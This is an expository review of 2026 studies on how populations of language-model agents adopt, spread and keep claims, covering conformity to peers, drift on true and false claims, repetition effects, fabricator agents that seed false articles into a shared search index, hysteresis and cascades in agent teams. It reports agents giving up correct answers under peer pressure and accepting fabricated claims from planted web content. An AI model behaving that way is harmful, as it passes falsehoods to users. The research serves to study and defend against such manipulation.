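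Baumann and Starnini point out that one should expect good agreement, because these agents see only the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to exactly those things. The prediction fails badly when it leaves out k, which is a more informative result.

### Why an average curve fails

To remove the dependence on the number of contacts, k, the researchers treated each curve as a function of the proportion m/k and averaged the curves over all values of k in the network. On the network with hubs, this average predicts that every post tips at a seed fraction of 1% or less. The true figures are between 4% and 13%, so an operator who relied on the average would expect posts to take over the network when they would not.

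The error arises because the average counts each number of contacts equally, so agents with ten or more contacts account for 94% of the average but make up only 11% of that network. The average curve therefore resembles a hub's, and hubs share at lower proportions than ordinary agents do. Weighting the curves by how many agents have each number of contacts cuts the average error in predicted cascade size, across all posts and networks, from 14 percentage points of the population to 9. Weighting by how often a cascade reaches each kind of agent cuts it to 8. Neither weighting gets the error below about 3 points in any case.

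No fixed correction would work either, because the error can go in both directions. An agent that follows three accounts, one of which has shared the gun post, shares it 82% of the time. The average curve predicts 45%, so it misses a cascade that spreads through most of the sparsest network. For the other three posts on the same network, the average curve predicts too much spread.

A majority force measured in a single large group, where each agent sees everyone, can't simply be carried over to a network. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response curve of an agent with 155 contacts. Every network tipped at a seed fraction of 0.5% when they applied the curve to the proportion of an agent's contacts who were sharing, but cascades hardly grew beyond the seeds when they applied it to the number.

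All these figures come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Predicting a population of agents with memories, different personas or access to their contacts' arguments would take more measurements, since each could change how an agent responds.

### Predictability without a right answer

None of these experiments can show whether popularity tracks the truth, because neither "k" nor "z" is a correct answer and the political positions are contested. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that his first experiment had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer".

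Content affects the outcome. On the sparsest network, the gun post tips at a seed fraction of 1.6%, and no other post tips below 18%. But this difference reflects how readily mistral:7b shares the post after seeing one supporter. If a false factual claim had the same response curve, the equation would predict the same cascade just as accurately. Predicting which claim will dominate is therefore no evidence that the claim is correct. To test whether cascades track truth with this method, a researcher would have to measure the response curves of true and false claims at the same supporter counts and calculate the outcome each curve produces.

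Results on questions with right answers have been mixed. Dolan reports another study by De Marzo's group, in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models made no mistakes alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt listed other participants' wrong answers.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that groups discussing competition mathematics problems switched from a wrong initial majority to the right answer more often than the reverse. This held for all four AI models tested, in groups of 32 agents that talked for eight rounds. In the magnet model fitted to these groups, agents with the correct answer exerted the stronger pull. When the agents discussed political statements instead, majorities shifted from left to right more often than from right to left, and the same kind of formula described that shift too. The agents sent each other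 reasons along with their answers, so the stronger pull of correct agents may come from better arguments, which a bare count of answers would not convey.

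## The same agents given true and false claims

An agent that adopts a false claim from its peers may have judged the claim badly, or it may agree with most of what it hears. Experiments that use only false claims can't distinguish these explanations. They also give a perfect score to an agent that ignores its peers, even though it would never learn anything from them. Giving the same agents true claims as well shows whether they respond differently to true and false claims.

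### Drift

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gave the same agents true and false claims, using eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The study tracks each agent's credence, the probability it gives to a claim being true. Dhayalkar asked for a two-digit percentage and averaged all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so the measurement has no sampling noise.

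Each test was a short chat in which the model appeared to have already stated a credence. The model then received one peer's estimate and gave a revised credence. The starting credence and the peer's estimate each took seven values from 5% to 95%. The test used 45 claims: 15 true ones, such as that octopuses have three hearts; 15 popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory; and 15 with no settled answer. Four wordings of the peer's message and a control without a peer brought the total to 73,080 measurements.

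Drift is the average change in credence after hearing a peer. Every pair of credences appears in both orders, so if a model always moved a fixed fraction of the way toward its peer, one agent's rise would cancel the other's fall and drift would be zero. Classical theories of consensus assume this kind of averaging. If influence is balanced, the population's mean credence never changes, and everyone ends up at the average of the starting opinions.

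If drift raises the mean by b each round, the mean rises by Tb over T rounds, until it reaches certainty. At b = 0.02, a population that starts at 10% takes 45 rounds to become certain and one that starts at 60% takes 20, so the starting point affects only how long the process takes. The population ends up believing a false claim if b stays positive and rejecting it if b stays negative.

Suppose two kinds of agent drift by +0.04 per round on true claims. On false claims, the first kind also drifts by +0.04 and the second by −0.04. Starting from 50%, both populations reach 90% on a true claim after ten rounds. On a false claim, the first again reaches 90% while the second falls to 10%. If we tested them only on true claims, they would seem equally good at learning from peers. The gap between an agent's two drifts measures its discernment, which is zero for the first kind and 0.08 for the second.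 The average of the two drifts measures general agreeableness, which is 0.04 for the first kind and zero for the second.

Dhayalkar's measured drifts are below. The last column describes simulated populations discussing false claims.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Gap | Simulated populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | −0.019 | Believe them |
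| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | +0.004 | Believe them |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | +0.073 | Reject them |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | +0.117 | Believe them in 88% of runs |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | +0.094 | Believe them in 83% of runs |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | +0.134 | Reject them |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | +0.275 | Reject them |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | +0.147 | Reject them |

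### What populations end up believing

Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a function and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Each model had 1,620 runs on 27 networks, with average starting credences of 30%, 50% or 70%. The study also ran real populations of 12 agents for eight rounds on four kinds of network: one where any two agents could meet, a ring, a star and a small-world network, which is mostly local with a few long-range links. The simulations and the real populations both used one true claim, two myths and one uncertain claim.

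The two smallest models' credence rose about equally on true and false claims. Their simulated populations ended at the same level whether they started at 30% or 70%, so the outcome reflected the models' tendency to agree rather than early popularity or the truth. Llama's starting point also made almost no difference, but its credence rose on true claims and fell on false ones, so the outcome did depend on the truth. For four of the other models, starting ten points higher left the population about two to five points higher at the end.

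The real populations mostly matched the simulations. On false claims, the Llama populations ended at a credence of 0.14, Gemma 2 at 0.35 and Mistral at 0.47, barely a rejection. Credence in true claims stayed high for all three. The Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 populations ended at 0.73 and 0.79 on false claims. The Qwen 3B populations rejected the false claims, but also ended below 0.5 on the true claim that water expands when it freezes. Judging by the gap in the table, Gemma 3 distinguished true claims from false ones better than Qwen 3B did, but its populations still ended up believing falsehoods because it was more agreeable.

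Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 don't fit the simple rule, since their average drift on false claims is slightly negative. Dhayalkar attributes their rise to a strong overall upward drift, but agents' responses to true claims can't push up a population that is discussing one false claim. A likelier explanation is that the average includes credences at which the population spends little time. The drift at the population's current credence determines where it goes next, just as a response curve above the diagonal makes a popular option more popular. Suppose an agent drifts by +0.05 whenever its credence is below 70% and by −0.20 above that. Five of the seven starting values are below 70%, so its average drift is −0.02, yet a population that starts at 50% climbs to about 70% and stays there. The populations also discussed only two of the fifteen myths, and those two may not be typical.

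The network had little effect on the agents' final credence. In the real populations, changing the network moved the final credence on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the simulations, network connectivity explained essentially none of the variation. This may be partly because each agent heard one peer at a time and never saw how many others agreed. The network mattered a great deal in the resharing cascades that Baumann and Starnini studied, where agents saw those numbers.

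Some of this drift isn't social, because credences also moved in the control, where the prompt only asked the model to reconsider. Llama's revised credence fell outside the range between its own and its peer's 41% of the time, but it did so in the opposite direction to its movement in the control only 4% of the time. Much of its apparent discernment therefore seems to come from returning to what it already knew after the experimenter had assigned it a different credence. That protects a population against famous myths, which training text has often debunked, but it wouldn't protect against a falsehood that the model itself believes.

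### Does repetition raise belief or every score?

Popular claims also appear repeatedly in agents' feeds. People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect) and to like familiar things more (the mere exposure effect). An experiment that collects only truth ratings can't show whether repetition has raised only belief or every rating the agent gives.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, therefore asked about four things. A model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts each, choosing which to reshare or comment on. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, for truth, importance, interest or sentiment (how cheerful the statement seemed), with a separate run for each. The study collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements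 from four models. This table gives the difference between repeated and new statements:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, whereas Qwen shows a mere exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its other ratings fell. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, although the model followed early recommendations closely in the song experiment.

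The distinction helps explain the effect, but it matters less for what a population will believe. Repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings by as much as Gemma's, and in both models it moved the average rating from the "false" side of the scale's midpoint to the "true" side.

The main results don't separate true statements from false ones. Of the 100 statements, 65 are false, 25 are true and 10 are opinions, so most of the added belief went to false statements, but repetition may have raised belief in true statements just as much. The regressions suggest otherwise, because repetition raised ratings most for statements that were initially doubted. By Gemma's fitted line, a statement that the model would rate 2 without repetition gains 1.6 points from it, and one that it would rate 6 gains 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5, so repetition made the model worse at telling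 true from false to the extent that its first impressions were right.

The study compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether five exposures had more effect than one. The models could also reshare the repeated post before rating it, and a model that has just shared a claim may rate it as true to be consistent.

### True text as a control

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) gave agents supporting text instead of peers' estimates or repeated posts. "Benign" means that no agent is trying to deceive the others, though some have read something false. The researchers took 1,142 questions from three benchmarks, covering facts, moral judgement and common sense, and had Llama 3.3 70B write short passages pointing to a wrong answer. They tested Llama, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

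A false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. To check whether any extra text about the question would distract the agent, the researchers also tried true passages that supported the right answer, passages about something else, and filler. With one exception, the irrelevant text and the filler changed accuracy by at most 6 points. The true passages raised it, so the false passages must do harm because they are false, not just because they are relevant.

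It doesn't show that agents judge what they read, since an agent that believed everything would also gain from true text and lose from false text. A fairer comparison takes into account how much room each kind of text had to change the answer. If an agent is right 64% of the time, true text can correct at most 36% of its answers, while false text can spoil 64%. Expressed as shares of that room, the published accuracies give these net changes, with ranges across the three models:

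| Questions | Errors corrected by true text | Right answers lost to false text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 35–51% | 20–32% |
| Common sense | 22–63% | 20–35% |
| Moral judgement | 2–22% | 34–52% |

All three models followed true text more than false text on factual questions, which looks like discernment, but they did the reverse on moral questions. Becker and colleagues say that true text brought limited gains because accuracy was already high, but that can't fully explain the moral results, since single agents still got 17 to 21% of those questions wrong. Two models acting as judges confirmed that the plain false passage clearly pointed to a wrong answer for only 98 of the 381 factual questions, so some of the apparent discernment may come from the false passages being weaker than the true ones.

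The researchers then had three agents discuss each question for at least three rounds and vote. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent the true passage produced 48 to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent the false passage produced 25 to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. True information therefore seems to spread further from a single agent than false information does. However, accuracy with three informed agents was around 90%, which limits the full gain and makes one agent's share of it look larger.

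Discussion may not be what limited the false passage's influence. As a baseline, Becker and colleagues took a majority vote of three agents that never communicated, with the same number misinformed as in the discussions. When one agent was misinformed, discussion never did significantly better than this vote, and on moral questions it did 7 to 12 points worse. When two or three were misinformed, discussion did up to 24 points better, though not for every model and task. The researchers didn't run this baseline with true passages, so the advantage of true information could come from the majority vote or from the discussion.

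One version of the prompt added a sentence warning agents that extra information might be unreliable and telling them to check it. This raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had the false passage. When they had the true passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. But on factual questions, where true text could help most, all three models lost 3 to 6 points when every agent had it. With only 98 questions, the test could easily miss a small real loss in accuracy.

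### Larger and newer models

Dhayalkar's models and most of those in the repetition study are small, and none of the models in these three studies is close to the current frontier. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model on resistance, which is how often it keeps a right answer when all its peers give the same wrong one, and receptivity, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when all its peers give the right one.

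Models that knew more about a subject gave in to wrong peers less often, but model size made no difference. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the correlation between accuracy and giving in was −0.92. On average, models abandoned 23% of their right answers on MMLU, 55% on a set of hard science questions and 71% on a test of factual recall, where they have little to check an answer against. The more accurate models were also slower to accept correct answers from their peers, so their resistance came partly from stubbornness as well as from better judgement.

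Five prompts meant to reduce conformity all moved models along the same trade-off between resistance and receptivity. The strongest published one, which asks the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. This gives some reason to doubt that the warning in Becker and colleagues' experiment was as harmless as it appeared. Only asking models to reason through the question before answering improved both scores, resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, and only on MMLU subjects where models can work out the answers. On the other two tests, it produced the same trade-off as the other prompts. Hussain and Nielbo explain that reasoning gives a model new evidence if it can work out the answer, while the other prompts only change how much weight it gives its own answer relative to its peers' answers.

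Dhayalkar's method needs token probabilities, which developers of frontier models often don't fully release, but asking a model the same question many times would give a similar estimate. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did this in their sentence-completion test of six frontier models. When ten other participants agreed on a word that was not the model's favourite but that it sometimes chose unprompted, that word's share of the answers rose by 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other four models in between. The average rise was still 30 points for words that a model had never chosen unprompted but that were close in meaning to its favourite.

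Words with a very different meaning had almost no effect, so these models don't agree with just anything. But none of the words was true or false, so the test shows only that the models reject implausible answers, not that they reject false ones. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could still lead a model to a very different answer through small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

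## How false claims persist after their source stops

A false claim's reach is a poor guide to how long it will last, because a population that takes up a claim quickly may lose it sooner than one that takes it up slowly. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) measured reach and persistence separately in populations that could settle on a shared label. When populations running on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached consensus, their agreement was slightly stronger than in populations running on the 32-billion version. But they kept falling out of consensus, while the larger model's populations hardly changed after reaching it.

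De Marzo and colleagues saw a position outlast the agents who had pushed it, but that position was neither true nor false. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 540 invented claims about things that don't exist. They cite a real case from March 2026, in which paid articles promoted a nonexistent smart wristband and several AI assistants then recommended it.

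### How a claim comes back as evidence

The basic population has six agents, all running on the same model. One, the fabricator, argues for the claim. The other five are "honest", meaning only that their instructions don't favour either side. The agents share a small simulated web, which at first holds real background pages on related topics and no mention of the invented thing.

The fabricator acts first, and ten rounds follow. In each round an honest agent searches the web for the claim and sees the top three results. It also reads its neighbours' latest messages and its own private notes, then accepts the claim, rejects it or stays uncertain. It updates its notes and, if it accepted the claim, publishes a supporting article that the others can find in the next round.

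In one run with Claude Sonnet 5, the false claim was that Amazon has an internal drone-research division called Project Bindweed. In round 1, an honest agent found one article about the division and stayed uncertain because nothing else corroborated it. In round 2, its search returned two such articles, both written by participants in the experiment. The agent understood that it needed independent evidence, but it wrongly counted these as "two independent sources," accepted the claim, and published a third article.

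Recognizing that a claim is false may do little to stop a model from adopting it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that, in one set of logic problems, models adopted between 93 and 100% of the answers they had judged invalid.

Such transcripts show the loop clearly, but Yu and colleagues' measurements don't show that agents need it to accept a false claim. When honest agents running on Qwen3-8B published nothing, 83.1% of them still accepted the claim, compared with 84.4% when they published. This model rarely needed a second article, accepting the claim 88% of the time when just one of ten search results was fabricated. Republication probably matters more for models that require corroboration, but the test didn't include them.

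### Acceptance by model and plausibility

No model accepted more than 9.1% of the claims when asked about them in isolation. The table shows acceptance among honest agents after ten rounds in which every agent could message every other. In the last column, the fabricator always runs on Qwen3-8B, and the figures come from a sample of 100 claims.

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fabricator on the same model | Fabricator on Qwen3-8B |
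|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 84.4% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

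Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more resistant to false claims. But in their main experiment, more capable models also face more capable advocates. When the fabricator is a small model, Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate drops from 47% to 10%, and the gap between the strongest models and the rest widens. The main results therefore combine how persuasive a model is with how readily it accepts false claims.

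Averaged over the four Qwen models, agents accepted 97.8% of the highly plausible claims, 96.0% of the moderately plausible ones, 83.9% of the implausible but coherent ones and 82.4% of the impossible ones. Plausibility was therefore only a weak filter for these models. The last figure may overstate what the agents believed. One "impossible" claim is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number, and an agent could accept that such a paper exists without accepting its conclusion.

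Accepted claims also affected later advice. When Yu and colleagues asked agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, GPT-5.5 included the nonexistent item in 35.5% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 15.3%.

### After the fabricator withdraws

In the persistence experiment, the fabricator posted nothing and sent no messages from round 5 onward, but its articles stayed online and the honest agents kept their notes. Averaged over all 540 claims, acceptance went from 84.2% in round 5 to 84.4% in round 10 among Qwen3-8B agents, and from 63.9% to 63.6% among Llama 3.1 8B agents. Acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, and a fabricator that stayed active added at most 2.6 points.

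The fabricator's articles were still there after it stopped. Search was by far the strongest channel in the spreading experiment. In versions with search, 84 to 88% of Qwen3-8B agents accepted the claim, compared with 7 to 30% in versions without it. The natural next test would be to delete the fabricator's articles and see whether the claim persists through the honest agents' own articles and notes. The memory-only version, where acceptance was 6.6%, doesn't test this, because its agents saw the claim only in the question itself and had nothing to remember.

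Private notes can preserve an error. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory listed a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent repeatedly saw an empty pot, and corrected another mistake in the same update, but the false entry survived several rewrites. It eventually became vague and disappeared without explicit correction.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested persistence with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on questions the agents could answer. Five agents each saw part of a story in which an object was moved, and together they had enough information to work out where it ended up. One of them, a key witness, testified once and left before the discussion. A majority of the remaining four found the right place in 93 of 120 stories when a blank message replaced the testimony, but in only 37 when the testimony was false.

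By the last round, 273 honest agents were still citing the false testimony, and 197 of them adopted its conclusion. Some of the lost majorities may reflect reasonable doubt, because a second, honest witness had seen the same final move and the group had two contradictory accounts. But results were similar when the deceiver stayed for the discussion, and in that case about half of the failures across three models were majorities for the false location.

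### Prevention and correction

Yu and colleagues compared four countermeasures with Qwen3-8B, with the fabricator absent from round 5 onward. Of the two applied from the start, a reminder to think independently and assess information before relying on it reduced final acceptance of the false claim from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the background pages as official reduced it to 83.4%. Of the two introduced after round 5, one refutation article on the web reduced it to 57.1%, and a platform notice telling every agent that the claim was false reduced it to 27.8%.

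Unlike the early measures, the late ones had the advantage that someone already knew the claim was false and named it. The official pages never mentioned the invented thing, so labelling them gave agents no reason to reject it. If all five honest agents had accepted the claim from round 1, there would have been 30 supporting articles by the time the refutation appeared. That single article still lowered acceptance by 27 points, which suggests that the agents still responded to evidence but had found none against the claim until then.

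A more specific warning can work in advance. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to spread them and that persist after an agent's context is cleared because the agent has saved them in its files. A short warning about such ideas in the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune. A false product announcement is harder to warn about because it looks like any other announcement, whereas an idea that prompts agents to spread it is easy to describe beforehand.

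*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that a retraction has to reach everything other agents derived from the original entry, and that work on shared memory rarely tests whether it does.

### Adopting a claim and keeping it

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measures separately how peers affect whether an agent adopts a claim and whether it keeps one. The adoption curve is the probability that an undecided agent accepts a claim when a given number of its ten peers have accepted it. The retention curve is the probability that an agent who already believes the claim keeps it when a given number of peers still do. The main model was Qwen2.5 3B, and the claims were forecasts that the next day's temperature in Boston would be 22°C (plausible), 35°C (borderline) or 45°C (implausible).

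When the two curves differ, a population can show hysteresis, meaning that a consensus takes more pressure to remove than it took to establish. Suppose agents adopt a claim once 60% of the population believes it and drop it only when fewer than 20% do. Ending a consensus then requires pushing belief below 20%, not just back below 60%. Between those levels, the population stays as it was, so what it believes depends on its history.

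To test whether a false claim persists after its source stops, Banerjee and Moghaddas put 30 agents on a network and added permanent believers, who never give up the claim. They raised the share of permanent believers in steps from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero, while the other agents could adopt or abandon the claim. Belief took hold only after enough permanent believers had joined, but everyone then went on believing even after all the permanent believers were gone.

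On a plot of the share of all believers against the share of permanent believers, the area between the upward and downward paths measures the hysteresis. It was 0.067 for the plausible claim, 0.096 for the borderline one and 0.252 for the implausible one. If all the other agents had started believing at once, these areas would put that jump at roughly 7%, 10% and 30% permanent believers, respectively.

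The claim agents resisted most had the widest loop only because agents adopted it later on the upward path. The downward path was the same for all three claims, with full belief throughout. In the 60-and-20 example, a more plausible claim that agents adopt at 30% would have a gap of 10 points instead of 40, though agents would drop both claims at 20%. The wide loop therefore doesn't show that agents hold implausible claims more tightly. Mistral 7B adopted the plausible claim so readily that the loop had no area.

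The downward path is also a weak test of persistence. Once every agent believes the claim, each sees ten out of ten peers agreeing, so only that point on the retention curve affects the result. The result would have been the same even if a single dissenter were enough to make agents abandon the claim. The agents also received no new evidence, such as the next day's actual temperature.

A harder test of whether a claim persists is to push agents toward the opposite view. De Marzo and colleagues gradually moved their stubborn agents from one side to the other and back. They found that two populations with the same members and the same number of stubborn agents could hold opposite opinions, depending on which side had pushed first. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* measures persistence more directly, as the smallest share of committed opponents that overturns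 an established convention in at least half of 200 runs.

### Clustered and random networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's contacts tend to know one another, with random networks that had the same average number of contacts. When 12% of agents initially believed a forecast of 36°C, the claim reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With Mistral, the figures were 83% and 65%. Agents usually needed to see several peers believe the claim before they adopted it. In a cluster, the first few converts share contacts, so those contacts see several believers at once. This forecast sometimes spread and sometimes didn't. Network structure would make little difference to a claim that agents accept immediately or never accept.

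For most models in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the network made little difference to how many agents finally accepted a claim. Every agent could search the same web, so a claim could spread from one end of the network to the other without passing through the agents in between.

### What an old consensus is worth

People sometimes trust a belief because it has lasted. That makes sense if false beliefs drop out faster than true ones. Suppose a true claim has probability a of dropping out in any round, and a false one has probability b. If a claim has survived n rounds, the odds that it is true grow by a factor of

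((1−a)/(1−b))ⁿ.

If a true claim has a 1% chance of being dropped in each round and a false claim has a 5% chance, surviving 50 rounds makes the odds that a claim is true about eight times better. But if false claims are almost never dropped, survival can't improve those odds much unless the number of rounds is very large, however rarely true claims are dropped. In Yu and colleagues' two small-model populations, false claims hardly declined over five rounds, so surviving that long was almost no evidence that a claim was true.

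The number of articles is no better a guide to the truth when agents cite one another. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that only new observations add evidence, so relaying a report adds none. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models make this distinction, using claims about invented people. When three outlets carried the same text instead of one, acceptance of false claims rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 21% to 90% for phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The results for true claims were nearly the same, a comparison Yu and colleagues couldn't make because all their claims were false. The models had no knowledge of their own to draw on, so they followed the reports whether or not they were true.

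Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims. This fell to zero when a note was added that all three reports came from one wire story, but the note made no significant difference to the two smaller models. When the reports were worded differently, as agents' articles usually are, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the false claims despite a similar note.

Filtering the evidence before it reached the model worked better. Metales and colleagues grouped reworded copies by checking whether a later report named any new people, places or organisations, and gave the model one report from each group. phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from around 60% to 14%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. The check caught most rewrites by language models but only 17% of naturally occurring related stories in the news.

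Telling models to count each source only once is riskier. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when reports from the same source had independent errors. In that case, each report added some evidence, which the models had already been weighing correctly.

### Larger populations and the open web

Yu and colleagues tested populations of at most ten agents, and one fabricator did about as well among nine honest agents as among five. A larger population should not weaken the kind of lock-in that Banerjee and Moghaddas found either, because an agent that stops believing the claim by chance is still surrounded by believers, and such lapses average out in a large group. Establishing a claim may be harder in a large population, though. If 30% of agents must be permanent believers, a claim needs nine in a population of 30 and 300,000 in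 a population of a million, unless it can first take over a small cluster and spread from there.

The simulated web is a bigger limitation, because the only pages that addressed a claim were written to support it. The real web can look much the same for an invented product, as the wristband case showed. For a claim about something that exists, older pages would usually contradict it, and the drop to 57% after a single refutation suggests that these pages would matter. Honest agents in the main experiment also published only when they agreed with the claim. When they could publish regardless of their view, acceptance fell only to 80.4%, but most agents were already convinced, so there were few dissenting articles to find.

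## Claims that attract follow-up work in teams of agents

Besides accepting or rejecting a claim, agents that work as a team revise it, dispute it, assign tasks based on it and combine it with other claims. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, logged over 1.5 million such interactions to find out which claims attract this work and how unevenly it is spread.

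The teams had 8 to 512 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The tasks came from four benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (software bugs), REALM-Bench (planning) and MultiAgentBench (collaboration). Each team got about one task for every five agents. Seven communication structures determined whose work an agent could see: a chain, a star, a tree, a hierarchy, a fully connected network, a sparse mesh, and a network in which agents consult peers with good reputations. Five repeats of each combination brought the total to about 98,000 runs of 20 steps each.

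### A claim and its descendants

In this study, a claim is one intermediate output by one agent, such as a proposed solution or a criticism. Each claim is linked to the earlier claims it builds on, and these links form a graph. A claim that builds on nothing earlier is a root, and everything that descends from one root is a cascade, in the sense of spreading rather than of an informational cascade.

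Suppose a team has to find out why a program crashes:

1. One agent proposes that the date parser is at fault. This is the root.
2. A second agent delegates a check of the logs, and the agent that takes the job reports that the crashes began after an update.
3. Another agent revises the root: the parser fails only on 29 February.
4. Another contradicts the root: the program is running out of memory.
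5. The last agent merges claims 2, 3 and 4, and concludes that the update caused a memory leak and the parser works.

The date-parser claim started a cascade of size five, counting the claim itself, although the team ended up rejecting it. If four agents had only contradicted the claim, the size would also have been five. Size measures how much work a claim set off, which may include work refuting it.

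### How activity could attract more activity

Venkatesh and Cui model the choice of what to work on next as reinforced routing. Let xᵢ be the number of times agents have already revised, contradicted, merged, delegated from or otherwise referred to claim i. The probability that an agent takes up claim i next is

xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β,

where the sum runs over all available claims. This is the rule from the urn with merit, except that every claim has the same fitness, and β again sets the strength of the feedback. (Taken literally, the formula gives a new claim no chance at all when β is positive, since its x is zero. Models of this type usually add a small constant to every count.)

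A second quantity, λ, is the average number of new claims that each selected claim produces. Dasaratha and He's model uses the same symbol for an unrelated virality weight. If every claim leads to λ new ones on average and λ is below 1, the average cascade has 1/(1−λ) claims, which is two at λ = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Near 1, most cascades still end quickly but a few become very large. Above 1, some would grow forever if the team didn't run out of steps, agents or room in the prompt. Venkatesh and Cui argue that these limits keep teams close to λ = 1.

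### The size of the cascades

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Venkatesh and Cui fitted a truncated power law, in which the probability of size x is proportional to

x^(−α) × e^(−x/c).

A smaller α means a heavier tail, and the second factor makes sizes well beyond the cutoff c very unlikely. If we ignore the cutoff, α = 2.22 means that cascades of at least a given size are about 17 times as common as cascades at least ten times that size.

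| What they counted | Fitted exponent α | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the tree of subtasks from one delegation | 2.28 | 118 |
| Revisions in one chain | 2.41 | 74 |
| Agents contradicting the same claim | 2.16 | 83 |
| Claims combined in one merge | 2.71 | 33 |
| All activity descended from one root | 2.22 | 1,320 |

In each row, the truncated power law fitted better than a log-normal distribution (p-values of 0.001 to 0.006) and a power law without a cutoff (0.001 to 0.037). But for all activity from one root, it describes the largest cascades poorly. The fitted cutoff is 57, while the largest cascade had a size of 1,320. Under the fitted curve, the chance of even one cascade that large among the 123,400 in the tail is far below one in a million.

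A finer breakdown lists 64 exponents, one for each combination of four kinds of event, four kinds of task and four communication structures. Five fall outside the range of 2 to 3 that the paper gives for all conditions. More oddly, every exponent equals, to two decimals, a baseline for its kind of event plus a fixed shift for the task and another for the structure. Moving from a chain to a mesh, for example, lowers the exponent by 0.30 in all sixteen cases. Separate estimates from noisy data would be very unlikely to fit this pattern. The figures may come from a smoothed model that the paper doesn't describe, and comparisons between tasks or between structures deserve little weight until someone explains the pattern.

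Work was moderately concentrated. The busiest tenth of agents did 21% of it in teams of 32 and 29% in teams of 512, compared with the 10% they would have done if work were shared equally. Venkatesh and Cui call these agents "intellectual elites", but the figures measure how much they produced, not how reliable they were.

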